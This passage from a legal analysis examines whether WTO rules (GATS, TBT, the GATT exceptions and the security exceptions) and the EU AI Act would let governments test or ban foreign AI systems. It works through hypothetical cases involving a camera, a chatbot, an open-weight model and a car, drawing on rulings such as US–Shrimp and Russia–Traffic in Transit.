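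For services, the closest equivalent is Article VI of the GATS, on domestic regulation. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) suggests that national technical standards for AI services may breach it if they are incompatible with competitive global standards or extremely onerous to meet. The duty is weaker than that, because until members agree on fuller rules, Article VI restrains technical standards only in sectors that the country has listed, and only if they undermine its commitments in a way that could not reasonably have been expected when it made them. A government could hardly claim that its negotiators foresaw a test for chatbots in the 1990s, but the complainant would also have to show that the test lacked objective criteria or was more burdensome than necessary.

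According to the same chapter, an outright ban on facial recognition software may conflict with market access and non-discrimination duties under the GATS. Such a ban applies to the whole technology, so no supplier could avoid it by changing its conduct, and it could count as a zero quota under *US–Gambling*.

### The EU AI Act

The largest conduct-based regime in force is the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Article 5 prohibits particular practices, and no test or certificate can make them lawful. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives examples. A welfare agency may not estimate the likelihood of fraud from data unconnected with the claim, such as skin colour. A company may not scrape social media indiscriminately to build a database of faces. The Act also forbids systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion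 or political opinions, which would cover the camera in Case A. However, that prohibition has an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement. If the EU refused a foreign maker's camera while European suppliers sold similar ones to European police under the exception, the maker could compare the exception to the US exemption for menthol cigarettes.

In 2026 the EU added two prohibitions aimed at systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the amending regulation, a provider may not sell or release a system if generating such material is its intended purpose, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system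 lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art and on foreseeable attempts to get around them.

This wording addresses a question that American proposals for testing open-weight models have not resolved, which is whether a test should assume that someone will remove the safeguards. The EU counts clever prompts but not heavy engineering. It is still unsettled whether retraining that costs a few thousand dollars is "significant".

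The prohibitions are easier to defend under trade law than most of the American measures on foreign technology. They apply to European and foreign providers alike, and their exceptions, such as those for consent and medical images, don't favour any country's products. The European Union also explains in the preamble why it thinks the restrictions are narrow enough, which would help with a necessity argument. Timing may be the weak point, because the EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, a little over four months before the new prohibitions applied. If a panel treated the prohibitions as a technical regulation, the EU would have to argue that the harm was too urgent to wait the usual six months.

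Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to providers that put a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to foreign providers and users when the system's output is used in the EU. Providers that give a system away for free are also covered. Open-source systems are generally exempt unless they involve prohibited practices or high-risk uses.

Article 5 is of little use against the model in Case C because it does not prohibit models that help with attack code. The Act instead requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the dangers, including when they publish the weights. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and such an order would be the EU's nearest equivalent to "no model that fails test T".

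The car in Case D falls mostly outside the Act, because the EU handles AI in vehicles through its vehicle-approval laws. Other AI in regulated products, and AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, counts as high-risk. Its provider must show that it meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before selling it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, the main dates are now these:

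| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on sexual images and abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The EU postponed the two high-risk dates partly because the European standards bodies had not produced the technical standards that explain how to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published one standard, on quality management. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European committee in charge also adopts ISO and IEC standards, which would help the EU under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement if a foreign developer complained that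 the standards are European and not international.

The postponement brought a transitional rule that could disadvantage latecomers. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that enters the market a week after that date has to comply in full. The rule doesn't mention nationality, but if the early sellers turned out to be mostly European, a complainant could begin to build a case under Article 2.1.

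### Complaints in the TBT Committee

Members must notify the TBT Committee of draft technical regulations that may significantly affect trade and do not follow international standards, so that others can comment before the text is final. The EU notified its draft AI Act in 2021. A member that still objects can raise a "specific trade concern" at a committee meeting, which costs far less than a dispute and produces no ruling. Azevedo (2025) uses the AI Act to examine whether these procedures can reduce the fragmentation of AI rules.

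Much of the friction over digital products has concerned cybersecurity. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) records that China questioned the EU's proposed cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, and that no other member supported it. Lachmann (2025) studied a database of specific trade concerns and found that China, the EU and the United States are prominent in those about contentious subjects such as AI and cybersecurity, and that members increasingly raise concerns in ways that don't fit the idea of a dialogue to defuse tension.

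China's sharper complaints in 2026 are about an EU measure based on country of origin, a proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns. Feng (2026), in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, reports that Chinese representatives warned in May that the bill risked breaking WTO rules. In June, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, China told the Council for Trade in Services that the EU was singling out countries on the basis of "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors. That phrase describes the measure's legal weakness quite precisely, because a Chinese supplier can fix a technical fault but can't pass a test that depends on its government.

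### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Regional trade agreements that protect source code, the human-readable instructions from which developers build software, may also hinder a regulator that wants to test a foreign system. Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member country. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, contains a similar ban for source code. These clauses exist because a government could, as *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* notes, demand a foreign company's code for safety reasons and pass it to domestic competitors.

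The exceptions differ:

- Under the USMCA, a regulator or court may require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure.
- The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and products containing it, and leaves out software for critical infrastructure. A government may also require a company to modify its code to comply with the law.

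Both agreements also carry over the general exceptions of the GATS and have their own security exceptions.

The USMCA wording allows a Canadian regulator to demand the code of an American chatbot after an accident. It is much less clear whether the regulator may demand the code of every chatbot before sale, because a routine check on all products is hard to describe as a "specific" investigation. The EU's AI Act would be easier to reconcile with a clause like this, because it lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems only on a reasoned request, when access is necessary and other tests have proved insufficient.

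Critics think the clauses go too far. Bot Populi, a website that campaigns on digital policy, argues that any ban on mandatory disclosure would threaten algorithmic accountability now that every sector uses AI. The United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the WTO's e-commerce negotiations in 2023, and Azevedo observes that the negotiators left the subject out of the final text because consensus was too difficult.

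The clauses probably limit AI testing less than the critics fear, because a trained model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, and its source code is a poor guide to what it will do. A company could argue, though, that the weights express a protected algorithm. Test T doesn't require access to the code. A regulator can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and record the answers, and anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it. The clauses could matter more if a regulator wanted to read the code of the software around the model, such as the filters that block dangerous answers. China belongs to neither agreement, so neither clause protects a Chinese developer from a demand for its code.

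## The public morals and health exceptions

A government that breaks a trade rule by excluding a foreign AI system can still win the case if one of the general exceptions covers the measure. Article XX of the GATT lists ten aims, including public morals, life and health, and compliance with domestic laws. Article XIV of the GATS has a shorter list, which covers public order as well as public morals and explicitly mentions privacy. No WTO panel has applied either article to an AI system, so the guidance comes from disputes over betting, books, seals, tyres and, in January 2026, American tax credits.

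### The four steps

A defending government has to clear four steps, and failing one is enough to lose:

1. Its aim must be on the list.
2. It must have designed the measure to serve that aim.
3. For most aims, including morals and health, the measure must be "necessary". A panel weighs how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it restricts. The complaining government can then propose less restrictive alternatives. These count only if the defending government could realistically adopt them and would get the same level of protection.
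4. The government must apply the measure in a way that satisfies the chapeau, the opening clause of both articles. In the text that the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT* reprints, the clause forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade.

The Appellate Body read "necessary" as much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution to" in *Korea–Beef* (2000), a dispute over a Korean rule that made shops sell either Korean or imported beef but not both. It softened this reading in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), accepting that a measure need not be indispensable. But if a measure restricts trade as much as an import ban does, its contribution to its objective must be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant".

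Defences under the general exceptions rarely succeed. Rangel, in *WTO General Exceptions*, counted 48 attempts up to 2021, of which two succeeded, both about conserving natural resources. Nine failed on the measure's aim or design, 17 on necessity (or the looser link that some aims require) and 12 on the chapeau. Panels set the other eight aside, mostly because the dispute came under the TBT Agreement or its counterpart for food safety, which have no such exceptions. A government challenging an AI safety test would therefore do well to plead the TBT Agreement first.

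Rangel works for Public Citizen, an American group that campaigns against trade limits on regulation. The count understates how useful the exceptions are. It leaves out France's asbestos ban because the Appellate Body found no breach, even though the Appellate Body also accepted the health defence. It also treats the EU's ban on seal products as a failure, although the EU later corrected the ban and kept it.

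### Moral defences before 2026

In *US–Gambling* (2005) the panel defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct", which it said vary with time, culture and religion. The United States argued that remote betting attracts money laundering, fraud and underage players. The panel thought the United States should first have consulted Antigua about these problems. The Appellate Body disagreed because the outcome of consultations is uncertain, so they are not a real alternative to a ban. It accepted the American laws as necessary, but the United States failed to satisfy the chapeau because a federal law on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets that foreign ones could not.

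*China–Publications* (2009) concerned China's rule that only selected state-owned companies could import books and films, and that they had to screen the content. The United States didn't dispute that China could keep out material it considered immoral. China lost because its government could have done the screening itself and left importing open to others. The same reasoning would make it harder to defend a rule that a foreign chatbot may enter only through a state-approved local partner, since a regulator can do the testing itself.

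The EU's defense of its ban on seal products came closest to succeeding. The panel in *EC–Seal Products* (2014) asked whether the EU public was really concerned about cruel hunting, and whether that concern fell within public morals as defined by the EU's own values. It relied mainly on the ban's text and history and on animal welfare laws in the EU and its member states, and gave a little weight to a public survey. Canada objected that Europeans tolerate comparable suffering in slaughterhouses. The Appellate Body replied that a member may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns. It also accepted that certifying humane hunts was not a workable alternative.

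The EU's defence failed under the chapeau because of the exception for Inuit hunts. Those hunts can cause the same suffering as commercial hunts, and the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exception than Inuit in Canada.

By 2021 governments had invoked the public morals exception in six disputes. According to *Public Morality Exception at the WTO*, all six measures passed the morality test, but none passed both the necessity test and the chapeau. One of the six disputes was *US–Tariff Measures* (2020), over tariffs of up to 25 percent that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods in response to technology theft and other practices. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim that Tariffs on Chinese Goods* (2021) recounts that the panel accepted the American standards as public morals "at a conceptual level" but could not see how the tariffs served them. The taxed products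 had little to do with the practices. Importers could also apply to exclude a product, and officials considered economic grounds: whether it was available outside China and whether the tariff would hurt American companies. The United States didn't explain how these exclusions fitted a moral aim.

That finding matters for exclusion measures with a licensing system. If the United States invoked the public morals exception for its drone listing, for instance, the exemption for products with enough American content would probably defeat the defence.

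### The ruling on American tax credits

In March 2024, China challenged the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law passed in August 2022, at the WTO. The act gives clean-energy projects a base tax credit, plus a bonus if all their structural steel and iron is American and American parts make up a set share of their manufactured components, rising from 40 to 55 percent. The United States conceded that the bonus broke WTO rules and relied entirely on the public morals exception. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025) argues that China had come to dominate clean energy by means that offended American norms on fair competition, theft and coercion. The United States also cited forced labor.

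The panel rejected the defence on 30 January 2026. It first had to decide how closely to examine a government's purpose. Under a lenient standard, a measure passes the design step unless it is incapable of protecting morals. The panel chose a stricter standard, an objective assessment of the measure's text, history, structure and expected operation (Galbraith and Wu 2026, *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*).

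This part of the ruling may not last. The lenient view goes back to a 2016 dispute over Colombian tariffs, which Colombia defended as a way to fight money laundering. The Appellate Body held that the panel should not have stopped at the design step, and it went on to assess necessity itself. The United States has appealed the 2026 ruling, so the WTO has not adopted it, and a later panel could prefer the older approach.

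The panel next considered the four norms. China accepted that theft and forced labor offend American public morals, and the panel agreed. For the norm against unfair competition, the United States cited its antitrust laws. The panel accepted that a legal prohibition can be evidence of a moral norm, but the Chinese conduct extended well beyond what those laws prohibit. Zhou writes in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that the panel left open whether a government might prove a broader norm by showing that several laws rest on the same underlying values. The United States never specified what the norm against coercion covered.

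China also submitted evidence of American industrial policy, including the law that subsidises chip factories and executive orders pursuing "dominance" in energy and AI. The panel concluded that this evidence "cast doubt on" any broad American norm against "non-market" conduct (quoted in Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). The US Trade Representative's office called it "absurd" to question the American commitment to fair competition (reported in Kanth, 2026, *US slams WTO after losing major clean energy dispute to China*).

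The panel found that the United States had not designed the bonus to protect even the two accepted norms. Neither the law nor its regulations mentioned morals. The panel did not require an explicit mention, but the Commerce and Treasury secretaries had described the law in terms of manufacturing and supply chains. A project built with Chinese steel still received the base credit, so the steel rule "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". The rule also excluded steel from American allies that oppose forced labor and theft, while the rule on components let up to 45 percent come from China. The panel therefore did not consider necessity or the chapeau.

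The American lawyers may not have tried very hard. Naidu cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, who thought conservation or health would have been a more plausible defence and that the Trump administration did not want to defend Biden's climate policy on its merits. The ruling is still the closest look any panel has taken at what makes a measure moral.

### Whether morals can justify a ban on AI

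*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* makes the fullest argument that concerns about fundamental rights and national security can count as public morals. It says that these concerns exist in almost every society, and that a government can use its constitution or parliamentary records to show that they are part of its public morals.

The first premise is fairly strong for Case A, the camera that tracks an ethnic minority, because most governments can show public concern about racial profiling. But after the tax-credit ruling, a general promise of equality in a constitution may not be enough, just as antitrust law was not enough to condemn everything "non-market". The government would be safer with a domestic law against the specific practice. The EU has one in its AI Act, and a country without such a law might want to pass one before it bans the camera.

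The premise about national security is harder to defend. Zhou reports that the panel did not regard concerns labelled as economic or security concerns as moral ones. This matters most for Case B, the chatbot served from abroad. A government that objects to the chatbot passing conversations to a foreign intelligence service should probably plead the security exception or privacy rather than public morals.

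A complaint that a chatbot censors history is moral in tone, but most democracies let a domestic chatbot refuse any subject its developer dislikes, so a panel would ask what moral norm the complaint rests on. The public morals argument is stronger for a chatbot that produces sexual images of real people. When Indonesia blocked Grok, it already had a regulation on prohibited content and cited human rights and dignity at the time. The timing matters because the panel in the Colombian dispute gave little weight to statements that Colombia produced only after the case had begun.

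The chapter says little about design, which has since become the hardest step for a badly drafted measure to pass. An outright ban has an advantage over the American tax credit here because it at least expresses disapproval. The Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law* makes a similar point about the panel's doubts over incentives. But the ban has to match the moral objection, as a rule against any camera that sorts faces by ethnicity would. A rule against all cameras from the maker's country would keep out harmless models and let in ethnic-sorting ones from elsewhere, much as the steel rule punished countries that had done nothing wrong. A ban that let shops keep selling older ethnic-sorting models would raise the same doubt as the base credit for Chinese steel.

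At the necessity step, the maker's government would propose letting the camera in with the sorting function removed. The importing government would then have to show that the maker could restore the function with an update, or that inspectors could not reliably detect the function. For the chatbot, the obvious alternative is to block it until the company fixes the problem, as Malaysia did with Grok.

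The two American defeats therefore narrow the chapter's conclusion without refuting it. The public morals exception can probably support a ban on a specific, already unlawful use of AI, but it is a poor basis for banning a rival country's technology in general.

### A state that does the same at home

Many governments that object to foreign surveillance use face recognition themselves. In the passage Naidu quotes from the tax-credit case, the panel used American industrial policy as evidence about whether the alleged norm existed. It did not hold that a hypocritical government loses the defence. Zhou draws a broader conclusion than the passage supports, that a member invoking the public morals exception cannot also adopt measures like the ones it condemns. Galbraith and Wu go further and call consistency "a condition of moral credibility".

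On this narrower reading, the result depends on how closely the domestic practice resembles the foreign one. A government whose police match faces against a list of wanted suspects, with a judge's permission, can still claim a norm against tracking people by ethnicity if it defines the norm that narrowly. *EC–Seal Products* lets it be stricter about one kind of surveillance than another. A government whose police buy ethnic-sorting software from a local company would have great difficulty claiming that norm. The GATT exempts such purchases from national treatment, but a panel could still treat them as evidence about the norm. If the law lets local companies but not foreign ones sell the function to private customers, the government has the same problem the United States had with horse-race betting.

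### Conduct in another country

WTO law has not settled whether the morals exception covers conduct abroad. For example, the maker in Case A might sell the importing country an ordinary camera and supply the ethnic-tracking version only to police elsewhere. It is unclear whether the importing country could ban all the company's products in protest. Most of the seal hunts in *EC–Seal Products* took place outside the EU, but the Appellate Body declined to examine the question because the parties had not argued it. The tax-credit panel accepted forced labor in China as an American moral concern, and Article XX has a separate exception for goods made by prison labor, which concerns events in other countries.

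Whether a measure contributes to its aim depends heavily on how the government describes that aim. The EU said Europeans did not want to take part, as buyers, in a trade that caused cruelty. A ban achieves that aim by itself because it stops the buying. If the aim is to make a foreign government end its persecution, the measure's contribution depends on how that government reacts. The United States failed to prove that its 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods contributed to their aim in this way.

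Even the EU's version of the argument does not fit a ban on all of a company's products well. Sealskins come from the hunt that people object to, but making an ordinary camera involves no persecution. The importing government would have to argue that sales of ordinary cameras pay for the ones used in persecution, and a panel would want evidence of that.

### Life, health and harms of unknown probability

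Article XX(b) of the GATT and Article XIV(b) of the GATS cover measures necessary to protect life or health. The leading case is *EC–Asbestos* (2001). Canada argued that France could have let workers handle asbestos under safety controls. The Appellate Body held that each member chooses its own level of protection. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease, so it did not have to accept an alternative that left part of the risk in place. It also did not have to quantify the risk, and it could rely in good faith on respected scientists who held a minority view.

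These principles suit Case D, the car with foreign driving software. A regulator can run braking tests, compare crash records and refuse any car that falls below a threshold. It may set that threshold as high as it likes if domestic cars must meet it too. In *Korea–Beef* the Appellate Body thought it useful to look at how a government handles the same problem with similar products. If the regulator tolerates a domestic system with the same crash rate, a panel will not accept its claim to a very high level of protection.

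Case C, the open-weight model with weak safeguards, is much harder. The health exception does not cover stolen money or leaked files, so the government would have to rely on threats to life, such as an attack on a hospital's computers or help with making a pathogen. The harm could be enormous, but nobody can say with confidence how likely a particular model is to cause it. If a disaster would kill a million people, a ban that lowered its yearly probability by one in 100,000 would save ten lives a year on average. That might well justify the ban, but a change that small is impossible to measure.

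Severity counts in the government's favour, because panels more readily accept a measure as necessary when its aim is more important. In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body described the protection of human life as "vital and important in the highest degree", but asbestos had already killed many people. The WTO's agreement on food safety lets a member act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but Article XX(b) has no equivalent clause. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a case under the food safety agreement, the Appellate Body held that purely theoretical uncertainty is not the kind of risk a member can assess.

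Because the probability of harm is unknown, a government would want to give the panel evidence it can examine. It could compare what people can do with and without the model, ask experts to explain how the difference could plausibly lead to deaths, and cite actual misuse. For the risk that an AI system escapes human control, it would have to rely mostly on experiments and expert opinion. *EC–Asbestos* suggests that the opinion of a respected minority of experts would be enough.

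Proving that the ban helps is probably harder. Attackers can download the file in another country, so a ban may contribute only marginally even if the danger is real. *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* makes the government's task somewhat easier. Brazil had banned imported retreaded tyres because waste tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. The Appellate Body allowed Brazil to rely on reasoned projections instead of measured results, and recognised that some health policies work only in combination and over many years. A ban on hosting the model, within a programme that also covered domestic models, would fit that description better than an import ban alone.

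### Privacy

Article XIV(c) of the GATS covers measures that secure compliance with domestic laws, including laws that protect privacy when companies process people's personal data. No panel has decided a privacy defence. A government raising one would have to show that its privacy law is itself consistent with the GATS, that the measure enforces that law, and that the measure is necessary.

This is the natural defence for Italy's order against DeepSeek. It also fits the spying complaint in Case B better than the public morals exception does, as long as the government can identify which rule the chatbot broke. It covers personal data, so it would probably not reach a system that uses anonymous data to disadvantage a whole group, which would have to come under public morals.

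For the camera in Case A, the government could use the GATT's general exception for enforcing domestic laws, which doesn't mention privacy but doesn't exclude it either. Rangel found that this exception accounted for six of the nine defences that failed at the first stage. One reason such defences fail is that the law must be part of the country's own legal system. India lost on this point in a dispute over solar panels because it had cited international climate instruments. A government that wanted to enforce an international declaration on AI ethics would first have to write it into domestic law.

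### Shrimp, turtles and the chapeau

Whichever aim a government relies on, it still has to satisfy the chapeau, and *US–Shrimp* (1998) is the clearest guide to what that takes. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles, which can escape if the net has a special trapdoor. The United States required its own boats to use one, and banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation but found several faults in how the United States applied it:

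- It expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions.
- It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat that caught them had used the trapdoor.
- It negotiated a turtle agreement with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four complainants.
- It gave some Caribbean and Atlantic countries three years to adapt, and the complainants about four months.
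- It did not give applicants a hearing or written reasons for a refusal.

In US–Shrimp, the United States refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught in nets with trapdoors that let turtles escape. Those shrimp are the closest parallel in WTO case law to a safe AI model from a banned country, which an origin-based ban excludes even if its developer has met all of the government's requirements. The Appellate Body also faulted the United States for not giving exporting countries a formal hearing. The same criticism would apply to licensing schemes such as the American one for connected cars, which does not publish its decisions, if a government ever had to defend one under the general exceptions.

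The ruling on negotiation applied the chapeau, which concerns unequal treatment. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The ruling is therefore consistent with *US–Gambling*, in which the United States did not have to consult Antigua. A government that agrees on AI tests with its allies and then bans models from everyone else, without offering them similar talks, would be open to the same objection of unequal treatment.

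A government might defend an origin-based ban by arguing that the "same conditions" don't prevail in the banned country, because its law can force companies to help the intelligence services. It would then have to treat every country with such a law alike. This would be awkward for the EU if it excluded Chinese chatbots over intelligence services' access to data, because in 2020 its highest court struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States on the ground that American surveillance law did not protect Europeans adequately. To justify treating the two countries differently, the EU would have to rely on the safeguards that the United States has promised since then.

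The United States kept its shrimp law but applied it differently. It began to accept foreign programmes that were comparable in effect to its own, let in shrimp from uncertified countries if the boats had used the trapdoor, and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure, as long as the United States kept seriously trying to reach an agreement.

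## The national security exceptions

An origin-based ban would usually fail the chapeau of the general exceptions, so governments that adopt one tend to justify it on security grounds, as the United States does for cars and drones. The security exceptions have no chapeau, and a government that uses them doesn't have to show that a milder measure would have failed. But they apply only in a few circumstances, and the United States disputes that a panel may check whether those circumstances exist.

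### What the articles permit

Article XXI(a) of the GATT lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A government could use it to protect an informant who had revealed a backdoor in a foreign model. The provision covers only information, so the government would still have to defend the ban with whatever evidence it was willing to show.

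Paragraph (b) can excuse the ban itself. It preserves a member's right to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls into one of three categories:

- (i) action relating to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials from which they come;
- (ii) action relating to trade in arms, ammunition and implements of war, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly serves to supply a military establishment;
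- (iii) action taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

The nuclear category has little to do with AI. The Appellate Body has read "relating to" elsewhere in the GATT as requiring a close and genuine relationship between means and ends. A ban on software for designing uranium centrifuges might have such a relationship with fissionable material, but a ban on a chatbot that can explain nuclear physics almost certainly would not.

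Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter for maintaining international peace and security. The standard example is an embargo that the UN Security Council has ordered.

Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, which covers services, uses nearly the same wording as the exception for goods. Its military category covers services that provision a military establishment and doesn't mention arms, and its nuclear category adds materials for fusion. A second paragraph requires members to tell the Council for Trade in Services about their security measures "to the fullest extent possible", and to say when the measures end. The wording is close enough that a panel would probably read the two articles alike, so the rulings on goods are a fair guide to a ban on a chatbot supplied from abroad.

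### Russia's transit bans

Governments rarely invoked Article XXI for nearly seventy years, and no panel had interpreted it before *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and fighting began in eastern Ukraine, Russia restricted Ukrainian freight crossing its territory. From January 2016, lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan had to detour through Belarus and carry special seals and registration cards. From July 2016, Russia barred some goods from transit altogether. When Ukraine filed a complaint, Russia barely defended the measures and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a member had invoked Article XXI. On this view the exception is self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether it applies and no panel may review the decision. The United States, a third party in the dispute, agreed that the panel could make no findings.

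The WTO panel report *Russia* (2019) rejects that view. The panel reasoned first that a tribunal may determine its own jurisdiction, and that the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security cases. It then asked what the words "which it considers" leave to the government to decide. They could cover only whether the measure is necessary, or also what security interests are at stake, or even whether one of the three categories applies. The panel ruled out the widest reading because the categories limit a government's discretion, and they could not do so if the government also decided whether they were met. An outsider can check whether a war is going on and whether a measure dates from that war.

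| Question | Who decides | How strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Does one of the three categories apply? | The panel | On objective facts |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state | In good faith, with more explanation the further the situation is from armed conflict |
| Does the measure have a connection with those interests? | The panel | The connection must not be implausible |
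| Is the measure necessary? | The state | No review |

On the first question, the panel described an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes don't qualify. Russia was reluctant to name its emergency. It asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border, refugees and sanctions, then cited a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea. The panel accepted this as sufficient, noting that the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and that several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. It considered it irrelevant who was to blame.

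Russia also relied on paragraph (a) to avoid explaining its security interests, and Ukraine objected that this let Russia escape its burden of proof. The panel found Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so close to open war. A government with a less obvious emergency would have to explain its interests more specifically.

The panel then found the restrictions plausibly connected with the conflict, left Russia to judge whether they were necessary, and ruled in Russia's favour. Ukraine had argued that the 2016 measures were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were an immediate response to that agreement, but thought Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected with the events that led to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), an article on the ruling, calls this reasoning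 circular and argues for stricter scrutiny. The criticism seems fair, since a government with an economic motive can often tie it to a wider conflict. Under the panel's reasoning, American legislators' commercial remarks about Chinese cars would not necessarily defeat a security defence.

### The American reading and the drafting history

The United States argues that everything in paragraph (b) after "which it considers" can be read grammatically as one clause, so that the state also judges whether there is an emergency. The panel in the Russian case conceded that the words alone could be read this way. The United States also argues that a court has no legal standard for deciding such questions, which it called "inherently political and subjective" in its opening statement to a later panel, USTR's *United States* (2021). It says it has held this view for more than 70 years. The panel in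 the Russian case reviewed governments' statements about Article XXI over that period and found no common understanding either way.

The drafting history of the exception is awkward for the United States because American officials wrote the first drafts. The text was meant for the charter of an International Trade Organization that never came into being, and the GATT took it over. The panel relied partly on a study by Kenneth Vandevelde, a historian of investment treaties, who read the American delegation's internal papers. In July 1947 the delegation was divided. The War Department's representative wanted each country to have independent power to interpret the exception. Others feared that countries would abuse this power, and one delegate thought it would be better "to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include it. The second group won the vote. Its proposal let a country judge whether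 a measure was necessary, but not whether it met the other conditions.

Later that month the Dutch delegate asked what "emergency" meant, and whether the Netherlands could protect its farmers on the ground that several peace treaties were still unsigned. The American delegate replied that the drafters had been thinking mainly of the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it had to control its imports and exports. The delegate added that the exception should not be so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security".

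The United States can draw on the same discussion. The delegate said that a country must be able to determine its own security interests. When Australia asked whether the exception would escape dispute settlement, the delegate said it would not, but that nobody could claim that an action under the exception violated the charter, and an affected country could only seek "redress of some kind". The history supports the panel on the narrower question of who decides whether an emergency exists. The public exchange probably deserves more weight than the internal vote, because the other governments that accepted the text never saw the delegation's papers.

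### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

The second ruling, *Saudi Arabia–IPRs* (2020), concerned the security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, whose wording matches Article XXI. Saudi Arabia cut its diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017. A pirate service called beoutQ then began broadcasting sports programmes taken from the Qatari company beIN. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and had failed to prosecute the pirates.

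The panel followed the approach of the Russian case and readily found an emergency, since breaking off all relations is an exceptional step between states. It took no position on Saudi Arabia's allegations against Qatar. The exception covered stopping beIN from hiring lawyers, because this was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qatar. The exception did not cover the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because prosecutors could have acted without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

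The plausibility test has some force even in a real emergency. Under it, a state in a serious conflict with a rival could ban the rival's chatbot but would struggle to justify refusing to act against a local company selling stolen copies of the model. Saudi Arabia appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members (Van den Bossche and Akpofure 2020, *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*), and it and Qatar ended the dispute after reconciling.

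### Steel tariffs and Hong Kong labels

The United States lost both of its own cases in December 2022. The first concerned the tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that President Trump had imposed in 2018, arguing that imports were weakening the economy and therefore national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought complaints. According to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the United States argued that the global oversupply of steel was itself an emergency in international relations, and the panel rejected this. The United States had also weakened its case politically by exempting several countries that Third World Network describes as closely aligned with its interests.

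The steel ruling matters for arguments about an AI race. A government might say that its security depends on a domestic AI industry, and that cheap foreign models threaten that industry. The United States made a very similar argument about steel. A steel glut or a price war over chatbots may contribute to a crisis in relations between states, but neither is a crisis of that kind in itself.

The second case concerned labels. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, and two weeks later President Trump ordered an end to the territory's separate treatment under American law. US customs then required goods made in Hong Kong to be marked "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that the United States treated no other member's goods this way.

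The WTO panel in *United States* (2022) agreed with the Russian panel that a tribunal may review the three categories, but it defined an emergency differently. It compared the English text with the French and Spanish versions, which use the word "grave" to describe international tension. It concluded that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", amounting to a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations. The panel described a scale from friendly relations to complete breakdown. Most political tensions, including quite serious ones, are too far from breakdown to count as emergencies.

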